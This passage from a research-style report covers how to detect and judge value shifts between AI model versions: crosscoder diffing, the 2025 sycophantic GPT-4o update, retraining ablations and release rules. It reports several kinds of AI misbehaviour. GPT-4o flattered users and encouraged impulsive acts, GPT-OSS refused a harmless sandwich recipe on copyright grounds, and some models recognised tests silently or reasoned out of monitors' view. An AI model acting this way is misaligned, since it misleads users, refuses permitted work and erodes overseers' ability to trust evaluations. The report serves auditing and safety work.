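A newer version often has a new architecture or new pretraining, so its internals can't be compared with the old version's by subtraction. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) was the first paper to use crosscoders on such pairs. Its version of the crosscoder assigns each feature to model A, model B or both before training. Features assigned only to A cannot help reconstruct B, so training no longer favors making them useful to both models. On artificial data with known answers, this method found more of the concepts exclusive to one model than a standard crosscoder did, but it usually produced more false positives too.

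One study compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3 8B. Among the features reserved for Qwen was one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Llama had one for American exceptionalism, and GPT-OSS had one for refusing requests on copyright grounds. The researchers had suspected that political features might exist but had not expected the copyright feature.

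To test whether the features cause the behavior, they strengthened and weakened each one while the model answered:

| Feature | Strengthened | Weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Communist Party alignment (Qwen) | Propaganda-like answer about Tiananmen Square, which Qwen normally refuses to discuss | A more truthful answer |
| American exceptionalism (Llama) | Claims of American superiority instead of a balanced answer | No interpretable change |
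| Copyright refusal (GPT-OSS) | Refused to give a sandwich recipe, citing copyright | Stopped refusing, but mostly invented the text |

Claude Opus 4.1 rated answers to 30 prompts at several steering strengths. Each of the two political features strongly affected the model it belonged to and had almost no effect on the other model.

Weakening a feature is more informative than strengthening it. If Qwen stops refusing when the feature is weakened, the feature was helping to cause the refusal. Strengthening a feature shows only that it can produce the behavior, so there is less evidence that the American exceptionalism feature shapes Llama's ordinary answers. Neither test measures how much the two models differ in everyday use.

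The results also depended on chance and settings. Across five training runs with different random starts or numbers of reserved features, the Communist Party feature always appeared, and the American exceptionalism feature appeared in four. Narrower features, such as one about Taiwan's sovereignty, appeared in only two or three. A feature that appears in half of all runs has a 12.5% chance of appearing in none of three. Testers should therefore train several crosscoders and record how often each feature appears.

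The method may work less well on successive versions than on models from different companies. In preliminary experiments, Jiralerspong and Bricken found that features could be hard to isolate with it when one model was a fine-tuned copy of the other. Many pairs of successive versions are much closer to that case than to a pair like Llama and Qwen.

The shared features can also translate a persona vector from one architecture to another. The researchers took a sycophancy vector from Llama, found the shared features with the most similar directions, and averaged those features' directions in Qwen. Steering Qwen with the result made it sycophantic in much the same way as Llama. A developer could use this method to track a named trait across a change of architecture.

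Models with larger differences in design remain hard to compare. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares an ordinary model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its parameters for each token. The crosscoder accounted for about 87% of the variation in activations, but nobody has yet checked what its features mean.

### Using these methods on a real release

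Almost all of this evidence comes from models with one planted change, from pretrained models and their chat versions, or from models by different companies. Few published tests compare two full releases in the same line. The closest examples are in Anthropic's audits. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company used model diffing to track how evaluation awareness emerged during training, which compares checkpoints of one version rather than two releases.

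Reading the results is a large part of the work. Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoders had 131,072 features, so reserving 5% of them leaves at least 6,500 to check, which would take a person more than 200 hours at two minutes each. Most of the reserved features did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behavior. The researchers therefore had a model label the features and looked closely only at those whose labels seemed concerning. This filter might have missed a feature for siding with employers, so testers looking for value shifts need a broader one.

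Reading every crosscoder feature would still not give a complete list of differences. Each crosscoder covered a single middle layer, and its features left part of the activations unexplained. In the Gemma experiments, that unexplained part affected behavior. Finding no feature for a value therefore doesn't show that the value stayed the same.

Newer tools translate activations into sentences instead of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this. Testers could give two versions the same prompts and compare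 the descriptions as they would compare answers. However, a fluent description can be wrong, and the training rewards accurate reconstruction without directly rewarding truthful descriptions.

Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has also shifted its main focus from fully breaking models down into interpretable parts to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so testers can learn less from its written reasoning. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey cautions that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defense.

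Testers should treat an internal difference as a hypothesis to test. If a feature about employers' interests is stronger in the newer version, they should weaken it and see whether the model's advice on workplace disputes changes, then write new disputes and compare the two versions' answers with a paired test. To trace the difference to particular training data, a developer can check whether the feature is just as strong in a control copy trained without that data.

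## Deciding whether a detected change is acceptable

Suppose a paired test shows that a new version sides with employers in 36% of workplace disputes, up from 30%. That result isn't enough to decide whether to release the version, because the developer may have trained for the change or it may be an unwanted side effect.

### Comparing the change with the developer's rules

Some developers publish rules for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. The October 29, 2026 edition groups its guidance under five values: being faithful to what people intend, limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to choose for themselves, and acting with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

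A version trained to the new rules should differ from its predecessor, so testers should write down the differences they expect before they see any results. The table lists expected differences for four pieces of guidance from Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026).

| Guidance in the October 2026 edition | Shift to expect | Shift it would not explain |
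|---|---|---|
| Style should adapt to what people prefer | Tone and length vary more between users | More praise for weak plans |
| The model shouldn't adopt a perspective because it thinks the user wants to hear it | Users with different politics get more similar answers | A lean towards one party |
| The model should support people's own choices | More answers set out consequences and leave the decision to the user | More answers push one option |
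| The model should treat side effects as real, even in an apparent test | An agent takes as much care with files in a test as in real use | More refusals to use tools at all |

This guidance gives no reason to expect a model to side with employers more often, and OpenAI still wants models to approach questions objectively by default. The six-point shift therefore counts as unintended until someone shows otherwise.

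The new edition also does little to justify a large shift, since Mowshowitz compared it with the old one and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He does object that "love humanity" and "be curious" no longer have their own sections. OpenAI described this change as retiring style guidance, but Mowshowitz considers it a loss of substance. If the next model version shows less concern for strangers, that shift will be harder to judge. The deletion made it foreseeable, but OpenAI never announced it as a goal, so testers should ask for an explanation.

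Predictions matter because the five values often conflict, so a developer can cite one of them afterwards to justify almost any shift. For example, when a user wants help with an angry email, the new guidance lets the model point out that the user might regret sending it, but the model shouldn't treat that guess as the user's decision. Testers should therefore count warnings separately from answers that soften the email without telling the user. Only a rise in warnings fits the guidance, though a developer could justify either change as "care".

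Whether the rules can explain a change also depends on their date. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list another revision on August 18, which clarified how models should handle false premises. If a version trained in September responds differently to users' false claims, the August edition may explain it, but the October edition can't unless OpenAI was already training towards a draft. Older editions are also dated, such as the one OpenAI (2025) published on October 27, 2025, so testers can match each version to the rules in force when it was trained.

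Testers can then score both versions against both editions. With an earlier edition, OpenAI began collecting prompts to measure how well models follow each principle. Suppose that on prompts about risky personal decisions, the older version follows the August rules in 88% of answers and the October rules in 70%, while the newer version follows them in 80% and 85%. The newer version has moved towards the October rules. If its scores had fallen on both editions, the revision would not explain the change. These scores need large samples and some human checking, since the judging models in Zhang and colleagues' study often interpreted the same rules differently.

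An expected shift may also fail to appear. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, so a version whose values haven't changed may not have learned the new rules. An intended shift can still be bad if it is much larger than planned or also changes other values.

### How GPT-4o came to flatter its users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model violated the company's own Model Spec, which already discouraged sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

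OpenAI builds such updates from many small adjustments, which it tests separately and then combines. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably made the shift larger. Memory seemed to make sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

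The update went through four kinds of check before release:

| Check | What it covered | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good results |
| Expert testing | Experienced staff talked with the model at length | Some felt that its behavior was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Nothing about sycophancy, which no launch test tracked |
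| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its expert testers named it. Some worried more about the change in tone and style. The company had to weigh their unease against the good results from its other tests, and it launched the update because users had responded well. It later called the launch "the wrong call".

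The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday, April 28, it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's A/B test of the update was weaker evidence than it seemed, because it treated thumbs-up ratings as a sign of quality and training had already rewarded the kind of answers that earn them. A model that had learned to please people would do well in both training and the test. A larger test would only have made OpenAI more certain that users liked the update.

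### What could have caught it

A fixed set of prompts that test for flattery would have been the easiest safeguard. Testers could have shown both versions the same weak business plans and compared how often each praised them. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but hadn't yet made their work part of the launch process.

Replaying recent conversations with both versions would probably have worked too, if a grader looked for flattery. The behavior showed up in ordinary use within days, so a sample should have contained plenty of it. The replay would have needed to include users' stored memories, since these may have contributed to the flattery.

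Open-ended comparison of the two versions' answers would have had a good chance of catching the change even if nobody had thought of flattery, because these methods are best at finding broad differences in tone like this one. With a hypothesis such as "praises the user's ideas more", the expert testers could also have named what bothered them. Measuring the model's movement along a sycophancy vector would have worked only if somebody had already chosen that trait.

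Reading samples of the training data would almost certainly not have revealed the change. One suspected cause was a reward based on thumbs-up ratings, and a thumbs-up on a single friendly answer looks harmless. A values questionnaire would probably have missed the change too, because a model can rate honesty highly and still praise a bad plan. Outsiders could start tracking the change only after the release, and because OpenAI hadn't announced the update, they didn't know to test that week.

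Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat behavior problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence is only imprecise measures or testers' impressions and A/B tests look good. It also planned to add an optional early testing phase for some updates, improve its tests of whether models follow the Model Spec, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

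OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 reported sycophancy scores for both GPT-5 and GPT-4o. Readers can track sycophancy across more versions only if each system card uses the same prompts and grader.

### Finding the cause by retraining

OpenAI called its explanation for the rise in flattery an early assessment and did not report any retraining to confirm it. A developer can confirm a cause by retraining the version without one dataset or reward and repeating the tests. If flattery returns to its old level, the rise depended on the dataset or reward that was removed.

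Changes that look harmless separately can still do damage together. In an invented update, a developer adds one reward for thumbs-up ratings and another for using what the model remembers about the user. The developer trains all four combinations and measures how often each model flatters:

| | No memory reward | Memory reward |
|---|---|---|
| **No ratings reward** | 10% | 12% |
| **Ratings reward** | 11% | 24% |

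Tested separately, the rewards raise flattery by one and two points, so the developer would expect about 13% from the two together. The actual figure is 24%. The extra 11 points are the interaction:

$$24 - 11 - 12 + 10 = 11$$

Two new rewards can together make training favor flattery even if neither would do so alone. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid answer 1.0 higher than a flattering one, and each new reward scores the flattering answer 0.6 higher. With one new reward, the candid answer still scores 0.4 higher overall. With both, the flattering answer scores 0.2 higher, and training begins to favor it.

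Interactions also make it hard to say how much of the rise each reward caused. Removing the ratings reward from the full update lowers flattery by 12 points, and removing the memory reward lowers it by 13. These add up to 25 points, but the total rise was 14. If the developer needs shares that add up to 14, it can average each reward's effect over the two orders in which the rewards can be added. This average, called the Shapley value, is 6.5 points for the ratings reward and 7.5 for the memory reward.

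Leaving out one change at a time is the best place to start, because it begins with the version that has the problem. With ten changes, this takes ten training runs, while testing every pair takes 45 and testing every combination takes 1,024. The method fails when either of two changes would be enough to cause the shift, since removing one leaves the other in place and neither appears responsible. If no single removal helps, the developer should remove several changes at once.

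Training runs also differ by chance. If runs with the same setup vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 2.1 points, however many answers testers collect. The 12-point drop would stand out, but detecting a one-point effect would take many repeated runs. When removing a dataset, the developer should replace it with the same amount of other data so that the length of training doesn't change.

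Repeating only the post-training saves most of the cost, and using a smaller model saves more. However, an interaction between changes in a small model may not appear in a large one. A developer can also go back to the previous version without knowing the cause, as OpenAI did. It still needs to find the cause before the next release, which may otherwise include the same mix of changes.

### A rule written before the results

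OpenAI already had encouraging results when it decided on the GPT-4o update. Writing the release rule before seeing the results makes it harder to explain away one that conflicts with the rest. For each value, the rule should name the test, the direction of change expected from the model's written rules, the tolerance, and the size of change that blocks a release.

| Result | What happens |
|---|---|
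| A harmful trait, such as flattery or deception, may have risen past its limit | No release until retraining or a larger test clears it |
| A shift beyond the tolerance that the written rules did not predict | The training team explains it in writing, with retraining results if possible |
| A predicted shift | Testers check its size and side effects, then start a new baseline |
| A shift within the tolerance | Testers record it and add it to the running total |
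| A predicted shift that did not appear | The training team investigates, but the release can go ahead |

The first row uses the words "may have risen", so the developer must show that any rise is within the limit. Suppose the limit for flattery is a rise of five points, and testers measure three points with 1,000 prompts and a standard error of 1.14. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 5.2. Because the true rise might exceed five points, the developer delays the release. If the estimate stayed at three points, testing with about 1,250 prompts would lower the upper end of the interval to five. The rule should set the size of any second test in advance.

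A limit is useful only if people can agree on whether a model has crossed it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, disagreed with Anthropic over one such limit. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. One difficulty was that Anthropic's best task-based tests in this area had reached their ceiling, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A limit for a value shift should therefore be a number on a test where scores can still change.

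Developers sometimes need to revise their limits. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, lists updated thresholds for two kinds of risk. But a developer that revises a limit should still judge the current version by the old one and apply the new one from the next version onwards.

The person who decides whether a change is acceptable shouldn't be responsible for meeting the launch date. If senior management overrules a block, it should record its reasons. The decision should come before the developer's own staff start using the new version widely, because by then that version may already be generating training data for its successor. Anthropic's report describes a review before internal deployment.

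### What to do with an unquantified worry

The expert testers were right about GPT-4o, but giving every tester a veto would block too many releases. Suppose ten testers work independently, and each feels that something is off about one in ten acceptable versions. Together, their vetoes would block 65% of acceptable versions.

A better rule is to delay the launch if even one tester objects, until somebody has investigated the objection. The tester picks out the answers that felt wrong and tries to describe what they have in common. Other people then read 100 pairs of answers, one from each version, without knowing which is which, and choose the answer in each pair that better fits the description. If they choose the newer version's answer 62 times, chance would produce a split that uneven only about 2% of the time, and the objection can be treated as a measured shift, which the table above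 covers.

If the pairs show nothing, the worry may have been groundless, or the description may not have captured it. When several testers remain uneasy, the developer should hold the release or limit it to volunteers who know that they are testing. The developer should also keep the previous version ready and decide beforehand which results would lead it to restore that version. Those results shouldn't consist only of user ratings, because the flattering version of GPT-4o did well on them.

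### METR's view of Anthropic's checks

A developer can follow its rule and still release a bad version if its tests are too weak. This was METR's main concern about Anthropic's assessment of misalignment, the risk that a model pursues harmful aims of its own. Anthropic had raised its rating of that risk from "very low" to "low" in August 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the "low" rating, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR (2026) had questioned the sensitivity of the alignment tests in its March review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, partly because the model might recognize them as tests.

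A clean result is less reassuring when the tests are less sensitive. Suppose a developer thinks a new version has a 10% chance of having a serious hidden fault, and its tests wrongly flag 5% of sound versions. If the tests detect 95% of such faults, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.6%. If they detect 40%, it lowers the chance only to 6.6%.

Developers can estimate how sensitive their tests are by training copies of the model with known faults and checking how many the tests find. The faults should be as subtle as the ones that matter, since a test that catches blatant flattery may miss milder flattery.

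Anthropic also argues that experience with its earlier models makes severe unknown misalignment unlikely in the current ones. This is reasonable evidence about risk, but it depends on new versions resembling old ones, which a test for value shifts has to establish. The company's report lists as a limitation that models' tendencies could change suddenly with scale.

Jurkovic and colleagues had limited access, working only from Anthropic's internal report. The company could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and they changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Such access matters because some of what a reviewer needs to know never appears in a model's answers. For example, OpenAI's Model Spec includes commitments about the company's intentions in training,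 which outsiders can't check by questioning the model.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warns that outside audits may come too early, because nobody has settled how to measure whether a model would undermine human control. She adds that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on alignment tests. Value shifts are easier to audit because a reviewer can rerun the comparison if given both versions, the raw answers, and a dated copy of the acceptance rule the developer wrote before testing began.
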